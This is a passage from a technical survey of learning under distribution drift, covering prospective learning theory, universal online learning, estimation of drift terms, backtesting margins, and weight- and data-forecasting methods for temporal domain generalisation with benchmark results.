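(1/t) Σ (loss of h_s on example s), summed over s = 1, …, t

is lowest. This differs from ordinary ERM only in that the predictor may change with s. The theorem uses a more cautious version that looks at the highest running average over a range of past times, in case the averages fluctuate. De Silva and colleagues prove that it is a strong learner for any finite family of processes that meets two conditions.

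- The classes H₁, H₂, … must grow, and the best sequence in H_t must have a risk that approaches the Bayes risk as t increases.
- For all sequences in H_t at once, the highest running average so far must approach the long-run average loss in the future.

The first condition requires rich classes, while the second limits how fast they can grow. Similarly, a large mechanism class makes it easier to fit the past without predicting the future.

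Another theorem shows that both conditions can be met whenever a countable class contains near-optimal sequences for every process in the finite family. The learner starts with a few of these sequences and adds others slowly enough for the averages to settle. However, the pace used in the proof depends on the probabilities of each process in the family, so a learner would need to know the family to follow that pace.

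### What the theorem leaves out

The restriction to finite families matters. Suppose the line on the circle never moves, but all the labels may flip once. If the family contains only two processes, one without a flip and one with a flip at step 1,000, the learner can wait to see whether the labels flip. If they do, the simple form of prospective ERM, with a class containing only the two labellings, changes its predictor at step 2,000 and is right from then on. But if the family contains a process for every possible flip time, some flips are still to come at any time t. As with two worlds that share a past, no learner can beat chance on all of these processes, so the family isn't even weakly learnable.

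The guarantee is also *asymptotic*, meaning that it gives no general number of steps after which the risk is low. For processes that repeat every T steps, De Silva and colleagues do derive one, because prospective ERM then reduces to T ordinary learning problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most 2ε once

t ≥ max { (64/ε²) ln(4C/δ), 16T/ε² }

where C measures the richness of the class. The required number of steps grows at most in proportion to T. For the 18-degree line and an excess risk of 0.1, the second term alone is 128,000 steps, or 6,400 full turns, although the calculation above gave an error of 0.005 after 100 turns.

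Finally, any finite part of an infinite future doesn't affect the average over it. A learner could be wrong on its next million predictions and still have the lowest possible prospective risk. The theorem therefore gives no bound for the next domain, or for any fixed horizon K, unless the hypothesis class links near and distant predictions. Periodic sequences link them, since a mistake made once recurs in every cycle.

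### Processes that forget their state

Some processes are predictable for a few steps but not for long. De Silva and colleagues use a chain with two states, 0 and 1, which keeps its state with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise switches. Given the present state, the best forecast alternates, and its error k steps ahead is

(1 − 0.8^k) / 2

This is 0.1 for the next step, 0.34 after five steps and 0.45 after ten. The error averaged over an infinite future is 0.5 for every sequence of predictions, so the prospective risk is the same for a good forecaster and a bad one.

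A *discounted* loss gives more weight to predictions about the near future. If each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the lowest possible risk is 0.357. In a simulation, a learner that estimated the switching probability from the data approached this risk.

De Silva and colleagues extend their theorem to discounted losses, but only if every sequence's excess discounted risk is at most a constant times its excess average risk. The two-state chain violates this condition because all sequences have the same average risk, while their discounted risks range from 0.357 to 0.643. The extension therefore doesn't explain the success of the simulated learner.

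They attribute the difficulty to the chain's *invariant distribution*, a set of probabilities for the states that stays the same from one step to the next. This isn't quite the reason, because a chain that switches at every step also has an invariant distribution, with probability one half for each state, yet anyone who knows its present state can predict it forever. Distant forecasts fail when the influence of the present state gradually fades. Even then, their accuracy doesn't always fall to one half. If a chain keeps state 0 with probability 0.9 and state 1 with probability 0.5, it spends five sixths of its time in state 0, so always predicting 0 has an error of 1/6.

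### Right on average, wrong infinitely often

A learner might do better if it receives every new label before making the next prediction. In the 1970s, the information theorist Tom Cover asked whether one method could learn to forecast any *stationary ergodic* process of zeros and ones in this setting. Stationary means that the statistics don't change over time, and ergodic means that averages over one long history match the underlying probabilities. The method's estimated probability of the next symbol had to converge to the true probability given the whole history so far.

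David Bailey proved that no method can do this. *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz, 1998) gives a shorter proof, simplified from one by Boris Ryabko. For any method, they construct a process on which, with probability at least 1/8, the estimate is off by at least 1/4 infinitely often.

The process has a hidden counter that goes from 0 to 1 to 2. From 2 upward, it either rises by one or falls back to 0 at each step, with equal probability. The learner sees a 0 when the counter is at 0 or 1, and a 1 when it is at 2, 4, 6 and so on. An adversary who knows the learner's method chooses the symbol for each of the odd numbers 3, 5, 7 and so on.

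When the counter first reaches 20, for example, the learner has no evidence about the symbol for 21. The true probability that the next symbol is 1 is one half if the adversary has chosen 1 for 21, and zero otherwise. Every estimate is at least 1/4 away from one of these values, and the adversary picks the value that the learner's estimate more often misses by at least that much. The counter keeps reaching new highs, so the errors never stop.

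But large errors become rare. The counter is at 20 only about once in a million steps. *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series* (Morvai and Weiss, 2007) describes a method whose average error shrinks to zero over time on every stationary ergodic process with finitely many symbols. The method looks up earlier occurrences of the most recent string of symbols, checks what followed them, and uses longer strings as the data accumulate. The chance of a large error at any given step also shrinks to zero. For these processes, a learner can therefore be guaranteed a small average error in the long run, but not a small error at every step from some point on.

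### When the target stays fixed

The proof by De Silva and colleagues builds on Hanneke's *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017). Hanneke lets the inputs follow any process but assumes that one fixed target function gives the correct label for every input, without noise, so only the inputs can drift. The learner's long-run average loss must approach zero for every target function, which is why Hanneke calls this *universal* learning.

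Whether a learner can have this guarantee depends on how often the inputs enter new territory. However the input space is divided into infinitely many numbered regions, the long-run share of inputs that fall in regions beyond number k must shrink to zero as k grows. All stationary processes meet this condition. Inputs that move steadily in one direction don't, and past labels are no guide to an arbitrary function's values in regions the inputs have never visited.

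If labels keep arriving, the learner can cope with more kinds of drift. Suppose the inputs stay at one point for one step, at a new point for two steps, at another for four, and so on. A learner that sees each label after predicting it makes at most one mistake per point, so its average error falls to zero, but if the labels stop at some time, it never finds out the labels of later points. Moïse Blanchard showed in *Universal Online Learning* (2022) that success with continuing labels depends on the number of different regions visited, which must grow more slowly than time.

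| What the learner sees after training | Condition on the inputs | Does one method work for all such processes? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | distant regions take up a vanishing share of the inputs | no, if the input space is continuous |
| new inputs without labels | the same | yes, shown by Hanneke |
| new inputs, then their labels | the number of regions visited grows more slowly than time | yes, shown by Blanchard |

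Blanchard's method is a small change to the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar past input. The ordinary rule can fail because it may copy a misleading example any number of times. The new rule deletes an example after using it as the nearest neighbour twice.

Hanneke also proved that no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process meets the condition for learning, even with unlimited data. We can therefore only assume that the future is learnable, even when the target never changes. *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* (2023) describes later results that allow noisy labels, and labels that depend arbitrarily on the past, for large classes of processes.

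### Time as an input

To test prospective ERM, De Silva and colleagues gave neural networks the time as well as the usual input. They compared these networks with three methods that output one fixed predictor: ERM on all past data, a network updated on the last eight examples at each step, and a Bayesian method designed for continual learning. They trained each method on the data up to some time t, then tested its predictions on the rest of the sequence without further training. The synthetic sequences contained 10,000 examples and the image sequences contained 50,000.

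In the synthetic problem, a number's label was its sign for twenty steps, then the opposite sign for the next twenty. The error of the network that took time as an input fell to zero. The fixed predictors did far worse. No fixed predictor can beat chance over a full cycle, because each number's correct label flips halfway through.

The image problems used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Four tasks repeated in a cycle, each lasting ten steps. The tasks covered classes 1–5, 4–7, 6–9 and 8–10, and each numbered its classes from 1, so a picture from class 4 had label 4 in one task and label 1 in the next. Random guessing has an error of 0.742. A fixed classifier that recognised every picture would still have an error of at least 0.35, because it couldn't know which task was current. On both datasets, the network with time approached the lowest possible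 error, while the fixed predictors stayed well above it.

Two further experiments separate the benefit of knowing the time from the benefit of a larger network. In both, the data switched at random between two tasks, with the same probabilities as in the two-state chain. In the first, the process returned to the first task every ten steps, so the position within each block of ten helped predict the current task. For two tasks with opposite labels, the lowest possible error is then 0.28, and the network with time approached the optimum. In the second, there were no resets, and knowing the time gave no advantage over ordinary ERM.

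Supplying the time gave no advantage under a discounted loss with a discount factor of 0.95 either. In the synthetic problem, however, a forecaster that knew the present task and the switching probabilities could have reduced the discounted error from 0.5 to 0.42. Supplying the time isn't enough for this kind of process because the forecast has to start from the present state.

### The choice of clock

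These results depend on how the network receives the time. De Silva and colleagues encoded it as 25 pairs of sine and cosine waves with periods of 2, 4, 6, …, 50 steps. The cycles in the synthetic and image problems both last 40 steps, so one pair matched them exactly. When they used the slower waves that language models commonly use to encode word positions, the networks did poorly on MNIST, because many of those waves barely changed over the relevant times. On CIFAR-10, attaching the time to the image instead of to a late layer raised the error by almost 0.2.

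*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) tested how the choice of time encoding affects learning on two processes. In the first, two tasks alternated every ten steps. In the second, the inputs and the boundary between the classes moved steadily along a line, so the task changed at every step. Networks that received sine and cosine waves did best on the first process, and networks that received powers of time (t, t², t³ and so on) did best on the second, but neither encoding did well on both. Choosing an encoding is therefore like choosing a mechanism class before the learner sees any data.

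The steady process also shows how prospective learning differs from universal learning. Its inputs keep moving into new regions, so no learner can learn every possible target. The network with powers of time could still succeed because it had to extrapolate only one simple trend.

The same study relaxed some of the original conditions. Networks given time as an input also did well when the number of examples per step varied randomly, from none to several. Learning from each example only once, without storing it, required nearly ten times the roughly 250 examples needed with repeated training. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, learned faster than neural networks on these small problems.

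De Silva and colleagues also ran an early test of language models. They showed Llama-7B and Gemma-7B up to 100 outcomes from a simple random process, described the type of process in words, and asked for the 20 most likely next outcomes. More data did not improve the predictions, even for repeated flips of one biased coin. They cautioned that this didn't settle whether language models can learn prospectively, and both models are now long out of date. Good predictions alone wouldn't reveal how a model makes them, because a system can behave as if it anticipates the future without simulating it (*Before the Choice*, 2026).

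### When predictions change the future

The results so far assume that the learner's predictions do not affect the data. *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to learners whose actions can affect it. The paper proves that a version of ERM approaches the best possible behaviour under conditions like those of the original theorem.

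Their test is a foraging task. An agent moves along a row of seven cells, and food appears alternately at two of them, then decays. The agent does best if it leaves one patch before the food there runs out and reaches the other just as new food appears. It has a single lifetime, with no resets. After 200 steps of nearly random exploration, their method needed about 20 more to reach the best possible performance. Three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms never reached it unless they received the time as an input, and even then they needed orders of magnitude more steps. However, the food followed a fixed schedule, and it is still an open problem how many examples such a learner needs in general.

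## Can the complexity of drift be estimated from finite data?

To calculate a numerical value for one of these guarantees, the learner needs values for its drift terms. Enough data from past domains can determine the terms that compare those domains with each other, but other terms compare the past with a future domain for which there is no data yet.

| Drift term | Type of bound | Data needed to estimate it |
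|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy between two past domains | slow drift | several labelled examples from both |
| Average prediction error of a fitted mapping on the source domains | λ-consistency | several examples from every source domain |
| Source mismatch D_src(m) | non-stationary complexity | several examples from every source domain |
| Discrepancy between the last domain and the next | slow drift | labelled examples from the next domain |
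| λ | λ-consistency | examples from the next domain |
| Φ(M) and Φ(M,H) | non-stationary complexity | examples from all K target domains |

Mazzetto and Upfal remark that estimating the drift between past domains is often impossible when each domain supplies only one example. Suppose someone tosses a coin once a day, and each morning a hidden random choice sets the chance of heads to 0.4 or 0.6. The total variation distance between consecutive days is 0.1 on average. But the tosses are independent and each comes up heads half the time, so the record has the same distribution as tosses of a fair coin that never changes. With two tosses a day, the drift can be detected because the two agree with probability 0.52 instead of 0.5, but it would take about 2,500 days for that excess to reach two standard errors.

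### Comparing two past domains

With n labelled examples from each of two domains, the learner can estimate their discrepancy by replacing risks with average losses:

max over h in H of | average loss on the first sample − average loss on the second |

The single-domain bound implies that both averages are close to the true risks for every h at once, so the estimate's error is at most of order √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension. The estimate tends to be too high, because taking the maximum favours predictors that happened to do well on one sample and badly on the other.

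For lines through the centre of the circle, this estimate is the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. When both samples come from the same domain, it averages about 1.23/√n for n points per sample, or 0.04 for 1,000 points. A turn of 18 degrees has a true discrepancy of 0.1, which is easy to distinguish from this chance average. A turn of 1 degree has a discrepancy of only 0.006, which is too small to distinguish with 1,000 points per domain. Reducing the chance average to that size would take about 49,000. Yet 1,000 noise-free points are enough to locate each line to within a fraction of a degree. The discrepancy is harder to estimate than the turn because the maximum includes lines far from both true ones, whose average losses vary much more by chance.

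When the second domain is the target, the main obstacle is the lack of labels. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore suggest using the label-free discrepancy, which can be estimated from n unlabelled inputs per domain with an error of order at most 1/√n. In spam filtering, for example, the distribution hardly changes within a day, so one day's mail can serve as a sample. If n is much larger than the number of domains T, all T estimates simultaneously have errors of order at most 1/√T. If conditions stay stable for long periods, as political opinion may between major events, one estimate per period is enough.

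The label-free version misses changes in the labelling, such as the turning line. It also has to allow for every labelling function in the class, not just the true one, which for lines through the centre can make it up to twice as large as necessary. And it still requires inputs from the target domain, which a learner in temporal domain generalisation doesn't have.

Computing the maximum can be hard too. For the 0–1 loss, it amounts to ERM on data with half the labels reversed, as in the doubling algorithm. Reversing half the labels makes even clean data look extremely noisy, and finding the best halfspace for noisy data in many dimensions is intractable. Linear regression with squared loss is easier because the difference between the two average losses is a quadratic function of the coefficients. This function may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, but Mazzetto and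 Upfal point to a method that finds its exact maximum over coefficients of bounded size by diagonalising a matrix. For neural networks, the learner can only search for the maximum by training, and an incomplete search gives too low an estimate.

Total variation is even harder to estimate. Two samples of continuous inputs have no points in common, so a direct comparison gives a distance of 1 even if they come from the same domain. Sorting the inputs into k equally likely cells helps, but two samples of n examples from the same domain still appear about 0.56√(k/n) apart. With 100 cells and 1,000 examples per sample, that is 0.18. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, so no realistic sample comes close to covering them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is hard to estimate for the same reasons.

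### Weighting the past by its discrepancy

If the learner has some data from the target, it can use estimated discrepancies to decide how much weight to give each part of the past. Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems*, study a learner with large labelled samples from T past segments of time and a small labelled sample from the segment of interest, such as data from the first few days of a month.

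The learner gives each example i a weight q_i, and the weights sum to 1. For losses between 0 and 1 and weights fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

R_{T+1}(h) ≤ Σᵢ q_i · (loss of h on example i) + Σ_t Q_t disc(D_t, D_{T+1}) + 2 Rad_q + ‖q‖ √( ln(1/δ) / 2 )

Here Q_t is the total weight of segment t, Rad_q is a weighted version of the Rademacher complexity, and ‖q‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The ratio 1/‖q‖² acts as an effective sample size, which equals m when m examples share the weight equally.

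Suppose there are 100 examples from the target and 10,000 from one past segment whose discrepancy from the target is 0.05. With all the weight on the target examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.12. Moving half the weight to the past segment raises the effective sample size from 100 to about 400 and halves the last term to 0.06, while the discrepancy adds only 0.025.

A second theorem covers all weightings near a reference weighting at once, so the learner can choose the weights and the predictor together, but its bound has extra terms. The resulting algorithm alternates between improving the predictor and improving the weights, keeping the other fixed. In effect, it adds each segment's discrepancy to the loss of every example in that segment. Awasthi and colleagues report that a simplified version outperformed Mohri and Muñoz Medina's method, which averages the predictors of an online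 algorithm, on every task they tried.

The small target sample also limits how well the learner can estimate the discrepancies. On the circle, with 100 target points and 10,000 old ones, chance alone would produce an estimate of about 0.09, so the learner couldn't tell whether the old segment in the example had a discrepancy of 0.05 or none. Without target data, it can't estimate the discrepancies directly.

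### Source mismatch

The source mismatch D_src(m) measures how well a mechanism m predicts each source domain from the one before. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the learner can estimate by *adversarial training*. A second network, the discriminator c, receives a mix of real and synthetic examples and outputs the probability c(z) that example z is real. Over all possible discriminators,

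max over c of { E_real[ ln c(z) ] + E_synthetic[ ln(1 − c(z)) ] } = 2 JS − ln 4

If the two domains are identical, the best discriminator always outputs ½, so its objective is −ln 4 and JS = 0. If they don't overlap, it assigns probability 1 to the correct domain for every example, so its objective is 0 and JS = ln 2.

Pham and colleagues base their proposition about representation networks on the result that the expected divergence left by the fitted networks is within order 1/√n of the lowest achievable divergence. The proof relies on G, the largest gap between the true value of the adversarial objective and its value on the samples, over all settings of the representation networks and the discriminator.

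1. For the fitted networks, replacing the true objective with the sample version changes it by at most G.
2. The fitted networks have the lowest sample objective, so switching to the best possible networks cannot lower it.
3. Going back from the sample version to the true objective changes it by at most G again.

Therefore 2 JS(fitted) ≤ 2 JS(best) + 2G, and the average of G is of order 1/√n.

The proposition compares the fitted networks with the best ones but does not give the size of either divergence. The discriminator's score provides an estimate only if the class of discriminators contains the optimal one, as the proof assumes. Otherwise the estimate can be too low. For example, a discriminator with a single straight boundary can't separate two bell curves with the same mean and different spreads.

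The error bound also contains the square root of the divergence, which magnifies small estimation errors. If the true divergence is zero but the estimate is 0.001, the square-root term, with its coefficient of 5√2, is about 0.22 instead of zero. When the divergence is close to zero, the error in the mismatch can therefore shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4), and at that rate halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

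The proposition also doesn't cover AIRL, the algorithm that Pham and colleagues actually ran, because AIRL has no discriminator and compares only the feature covariances within each label. Shifting all of one domain's features by the same amount leaves their covariances unchanged, so the covariances can match perfectly even when the two domains' features don't overlap.

### Backtesting

Φ(M) and Φ(M,H) are the largest amounts by which any mechanism in the class does worse on the target domains than on the sources. They would remain unknown even with unlimited data from every source domain.

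The learner can try *backtesting* instead of measuring the complexity of drift directly. Backtesting treats the latest source domains as if they were the future. The learner fits a mechanism to the domains up to some cut-off, predicts the later domains, and compares the predictions with the real data. It then moves the cut-off forward and repeats.

Applying the result to the real future requires assuming that forecast errors will behave as they did in the past. In the simplest version, the past errors and the next one are independent draws from a single distribution. Ordinary domain generalisation makes a similar assumption about the domains themselves. Here the assumption applies to the errors in predicting a domain from its predecessors, so the domains can drift arbitrarily far.

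The assumption can fail even when the drift is regular. Suppose the line first turns 18 degrees and then one degree more each time, and the learner always predicts that the next turn will equal the average turn so far. With fifteen source domains, it can test thirteen predictions. They are off by 1 degree, then 1.5, and so on up to 7. The average is 4 degrees, an error of 4/180, or 0.022. But the next prediction will be off by 7.5 degrees, an error of 0.042, because the forecast errors are drifting too. The learner could notice the trend in its errors in this case. If the line instead turns 18 degrees fourteen times and then 198 degrees, all thirteen test predictions are exactly right and the next one is wrong on every input.

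### How many trials?

Even when the assumption holds, the number of domains limits what a backtest can show. For one mechanism fixed in advance, N independent trials and losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average past loss within

√( ln(2/α) / 2N )

of the expected loss with probability at least 1 − α. For α = 0.05 and N = 20, the margin is ±0.30. A margin of ±0.05 takes about 740 trials. With one domain per year, collecting them would take more than seven centuries.

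The margin must be wider to hold for a whole class of mechanisms at once, as the maximum in Φ requires. For a finite class, the number of mechanisms multiplies the 2 inside the logarithm. An infinite class requires a measure of its richness, defined over domains instead of examples.

| Independent trials | Margin for one mechanism | Margin for 360 rotations at once | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures |
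|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.30 | ±0.49 | 0.14 |
| 50 | ±0.19 | ±0.31 | 0.06 |
| 185 | ±0.10 | ±0.16 | 0.016 |
| 740 | ±0.05 | ±0.08 | 0.004 |

The last column shows that the inequality is only part of the problem. A mechanism that fails completely on 14% of steps and predicts perfectly on the rest would still get through 20 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time. So even after 20 trials without a failure, no method that assumes only that the trials are independent can put the expected loss below 0.14 with 95% confidence.

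More examples per domain hardly improve the estimate of a predictor's average risk across domains. If the risk is around 0.3 and varies between domains with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of its average over 20 domains is 0.025 with 100 examples per domain and 0.022 with 10,000. The remaining error comes from the variation between domains.

Cutting time into shorter periods doesn't necessarily help. Daily domains would supply 740 one-day forecasts in about two years, but a learner that has to predict a year ahead still gets only one non-overlapping trial per year. Consecutive trials are also rarely independent, because slow changes, such as long market regimes, can affect many in a row.

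The same record of 20 past errors can support a stronger guarantee about the next error than about the expected error. If all orderings of the past errors and the next one are equally likely, the next error exceeds all 20 past ones with probability at most 1/21. The largest past error is therefore an upper bound on the next one with 95% confidence. A single large past error makes this bound loose, and the bound requires that the learner fixed its forecasting procedure before seeing the results.

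If the errors drift, older trials become misleading, and the learner must again choose a window. Mazzetto and Upfal prove their theorem for general classes of functions, so H can contain just one predictor. Their algorithm then assesses a fixed model by choosing how many recent test results to average, and its error bound does not have to cover the maximum deviation over a rich class. However, with the constants from the proof, the algorithm needs well over a thousand results before it can react to any change, and it estimates the model's present risk, not its future risk.

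### Drift budgets

*Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) defines a *drift budget* C_T that adds up how far the data distribution moves over T steps. It includes movement that the learner causes, as when a recommender changes what its users like. The budget measures movement by the *Fisher-Rao distance*, the length of the shortest path between two distributions within a smooth family, where a small change counts for more if it is easier to detect from data.

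Let f_t be the predictor in use at step t. The budget limits the gap between its average observed loss and the average risk that each f_t has one step later:

(1/T) Σ R_{t+1}(f_t), summed over t = 1, …, T

If the risk changes at most in proportion to the distance and the effects of the learner's actions are nearly linear, the expected gap is at most of order

1/√T + C_T/T

Zaichyk also shows that the gap can be this large. In the construction, the chance of heads alternates between one half and slightly more, and the learner alternates between two predictors so that each move of the coin raises the risk of the predictor in use. The observed losses therefore always underestimate the risk at the next step, and these errors add up instead of cancelling.

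This result concerns an average in which only the last term involves an unseen domain. If every label flips at time T+1, the average changes by at most 1/T, but the predictor in use may go from perfect to entirely wrong. The learner also has to know C_T, which may be impossible to estimate from one example per step, as the coin tossed once a day shows.

According to a further theorem in the paper, no method can estimate the one-step-ahead average from the observed data with an error below the order of C_T/T, because different drift paths can produce nearly identical data. The proof doesn't establish this, since it adds the differences in risk between two paths as if they all had the same sign, when they can cancel. The claim also fails for a simple method that tests each f_t on the example from step t+1 and averages the scores. Each score is correct on average however the distribution drifts,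 so for losses between 0 and 1 the typical error is at most about 0.5/√T, plus 1/T for the last example, which hasn't arrived yet. With T = 10,000 and C_T/T = 0.1, this bound is about 0.005, a twentieth of C_T/T.

Zaichyk also considers what someone can learn by monitoring a fixed summary of the data, such as a model's outputs sorted into bins. Summarising two distributions in the same way cannot increase the Fisher-Rao distance between them, so the drift in the summary is a lower bound on the true drift, apart from sampling error. High drift in the summary is evidence of true drift, but low drift may only mean that the summary leaves out what is changing.

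The choice of summary strongly affected how well measured drift tracked changes in a model's risk in an experiment on retail sales data, where the model's price predictions altered the data it received next. Movement in the binned predictions alone had a rank correlation of about 0.27 with the change in risk at each step. Adding order quantity and other business variables raised this to between 0.62 and 0.64. Over whole runs, however, a summary without unit cost followed the average change in risk more closely than one that included it. Zaichyk cautions that these measurements are not calibrated estimates of the drift budget or of the loss of accuracy.

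### Measuring how predictable the drift is

A different approach is to ask how much the past reveals about what comes next. *EvoRate* is a measure of this kind, based on entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. As *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (2025) shows, for a stationary process it equals the information that the last k observations give about the next one:

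EvoRate(k) = H(next) + H(last k) − H(last k and next together)

where H(·) here stands for entropy. For a sequence of fair coin flips, this is zero. For the chain with two states that switches with probability 0.9 at each step, it is 0.53 bits, and for one that always switches it is 1 bit. The measure therefore describes how much a learner could gain from extrapolating, rather than how far the distribution moves.

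Using it for temporal domain generalisation would mean treating each domain as a single observation, so the number of domains would again be the limit. Suppose the learner has fifteen different source domains and estimates the entropies by counting. Each of the first fourteen domains has exactly one observed successor, so the present domain appears to determine the next. The estimate is log₂ 14, or 3.8 bits, even if the domains came in random order. More data can correct this only if domains recur. If a line has 20 possible positions and k = 2, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three positions to count.

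Stationarity is also a strong assumption here, because it requires the statistics of k + 1 consecutive observations to be the same at all times, including the step into the future. Backtesting needs the same kind of assumption.

### What would count as a solution?

A satisfactory estimate would be an upper bound on Φ(M,H) or the target risk that holds with a stated probability and that the learner can calculate from its source data alone. It would need an explicit assumption about how future changes relate to past ones, because the same past can be followed by opposite futures. The bound would also have to be small enough to be useful with the fifteen or twenty domains a learner might realistically have.

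Restricting the maximum in Φ to mechanisms that fit the source domains well can reduce the estimate, but not for a class as rich as the cubic shifts of the bell curves.

The learner can also combine many histories. Forty hospitals with twenty yearly transitions each would provide 800 trials, enough for a margin of about ±0.05 for one mechanism if the forecast errors are independent across hospitals and years. A pandemic or new coding standard that affects every hospital in the same year would count as one trial rather than forty.

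## Do methods that extrapolate do better on real data?

Nobody can measure the complexity of future drift in advance, so the case for extrapolating depends largely on experiments. Researchers train models on early domains, test them on later ones, and check whether methods that forecast change beat methods that ignore it. Some forecasting methods predict a network's weights, some predict the data, and others learn features that link each domain to the next.

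### Forecasting the weights

DRAIN (Bai et al., 2022) treats a classifier's weights as a time series and extrapolates it. The classifier's architecture stays fixed, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, generates the weights ω_s for each domain.

1. At step s, the recurrent network updates its memory and outputs a summary of the steps so far.
2. A decoder turns the summary into a full set of weights ω_s.
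3. The classifier with these weights makes predictions for the examples in D_s, and training adjusts the generating networks to lower its loss.
4. An encoder compresses ω_s, and the result becomes the input for step s + 1.

Running the network one step past the last source domain produces ω_{T+1}, the weights for the first target domain. For later targets, the network can repeatedly take its own output as input.

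Koodos, the 2024 method for irregular time steps, compresses the weights, learns a linear rule for how the compressed weights change in continuous time, and decompresses the forecast.

Yu and colleagues (2025) try to separate predictable change from noise with a method called FreKoo. It collects the weights for all source domains and applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites each weight's path as a sum of regular oscillations. It then compresses the part of the path made up of the strongest oscillations and extrapolates only that part, using a linear rule.

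The Fourier transform needs evenly spaced domains, and the number of domains limits which frequencies it can represent. With fifteen source domains, these are multiples of 24 degrees per step, so an 18-degree rotation falls between two of them. FreKoo++ (2026) learns the frequencies instead. It writes the compressed weights z as a sum of *modes*:

z(t) = real part of Σ a_k exp(λ_k t), with λ_k = σ_k + iω_k

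Here a_k is the size of mode k, σ_k is its rate of growth or decay, and ω_k is its frequency. A learned weighting separates lasting modes, which oscillate slowly and hardly decay, from passing ones. To predict for a future time, FreKoo++ extrapolates the lasting modes and freezes the passing ones at their values in the last source domain.

One mode is enough to describe the turning line, because the direction perpendicular to it has coordinates cos(18°·t) and sin(18°·t), which oscillate at 18 degrees per step without growing or decaying.

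### What the attached theorems assume

Bai and colleagues analyse the uncertainty and generalisation error of DRAIN's forecasts. Their probabilistic model splits each forecast into two factors:

P(ω_{T+1} | data) = ∫ P(ω_{T+1} | ω₁, …, ω_T, data) · P(ω₁, …, ω_T | data)

where the integral runs over all possible past weights. Training supplies the second factor, and source data can test it. The first factor is the step into the future. The model assumes that the weights at each time depend only on the domains up to then, and that the drift follows a pattern. Accuracy on D_{T+1} therefore depends on whether the recurrent network has learned a pattern that continues.

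The theorem for FreKoo++ states its assumption about the future more exactly. The best weights at every future time must correspond to a fixed set of lasting modes plus a remainder of limited size. The loss, the network and the decoder must also have finite Lipschitz constants, so that the change in risk is at most proportional to the error in the compressed weights. If none of the true or learned modes grows, the excess risk at time t_s is at most a constant times

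ε_b + B (t_s − t_T) ε_λ + error of the frozen part

Here t_T is the time of the last source domain, ε_b is the total error in the sizes of the modes at that time, ε_λ is the total error in their frequencies and decay rates, and B limits the size of the true modes. The bound grows linearly with the horizon, at a rate set by the error in the learned rule, as it did for the slightly wrong rotation of the turning line. If modes can grow, their errors can grow exponentially, so training penalises growth in the lasting modes.

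The published bound on the frozen part is looser than necessary because it includes a training penalty that can't fall much below 0.75. The proof still holds if the penalty is replaced by a smaller quantity, the energy of the learned passing modes.

More importantly, the true modes have to govern the future as well as the past. If the rule changes after the last source domain, the remainder, and therefore the bound, can become large. As with the earlier bounds, this can't be detected from the source data.

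The weights may also follow a more complicated path than the data. Yu and colleagues tested FreKoo++ on rotating crescents with irregular time steps. A rotation neither grows nor decays, but forcing every growth or decay rate σ_k to be zero raised the error from 1.3% to 9.7%.

### Forecasting the data

DDA, by Zeng and colleagues (2023), is the neural version of the method that recovered a 12-degree rotation almost exactly. It learns to turn each source domain into a substitute for the next.

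1. For two consecutive source domains, a mapping network moves the features of the earlier examples and keeps their labels.
2. A classifier trains on the moved examples.
3. The classifier makes predictions for real examples from the later domain, and training adjusts the mapping network to reduce its loss.
4. After training on many such pairs, the mapping network moves the last source domain one step forward, and the final classifier trains on the result.

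As with λ-consistency, this works only if one mapping suits every step.

LSSAE (2022) uses a sequential autoencoder, which compresses the inputs into hidden variables and learns how these evolve over time. Pham and colleagues point out that the method assumes aligned data, meaning that each example has a counterpart in the next domain. This holds for rotated copies of the same images but not for photographs of different people in different years.

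### Linking each domain to the next

TKNets, the 2024 method based on Koopman operators, learns features for which a single linear operator maps each domain to the next. AIRL, which Pham and colleagues derived from their bound on target risk, allows the operator to differ between steps.

1. An encoder, shared by all domains, turns each input into 32 features.
2. For each source domain D_t, an attention layer combines the features of its examples with those of examples from earlier domains. The combined features represent D_t carried one step forward.
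3. After reweighting the labels, training penalises differences between the covariances of these combined features and those of the encoder's features for D_{t+1}, separately for each label.
4. A recurrent network reads the weights of the earlier classifiers and outputs the next classifier, which has to work on both sets of features.

On future data, AIRL drops the attention layer, which would need stored past examples. The encoder stays fixed after training, while the recurrent network produces a new classifier for each step. AIRL therefore extrapolates only the last two layers, which have 1,089 weights for two classes and 1,386 for ten.

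Pham and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributes on Circle-Hard, where the steps keep getting larger. The full method reached 73.5% accuracy. With a fixed classifier it reached 69.1%, and without the attention layer it reached 65.5%, slightly below ERM's 66.9%.

### Constructed and natural drift

In their main experiment, Pham and colleagues trained each method on the first half of the domains and tested it on the next five. They then added a domain to the training data, retrained and tested again, until they reached the end of the sequence. They repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds. The drift is constructed in Circle, Circle-Hard and the rotated digits, and natural in the yearbook portraits and CLEAR, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object from 2004 to 2014.

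| Dataset | ERM | Best other method | AIRL | Share of ERM's errors that AIRL avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 89.6% | 91.8% (TKNets) | 92.3% | 26% |
| Circle-Hard | 66.9% | 68.3% (EWC) | 73.5% | 20% |
| Digits, 6 degrees per step | 56.6% | 78.2% (DDA) | 77.5% | 48% |
| Yearbook | 90.8% | 92.1% (TKNets) | 93.1% | 25% |
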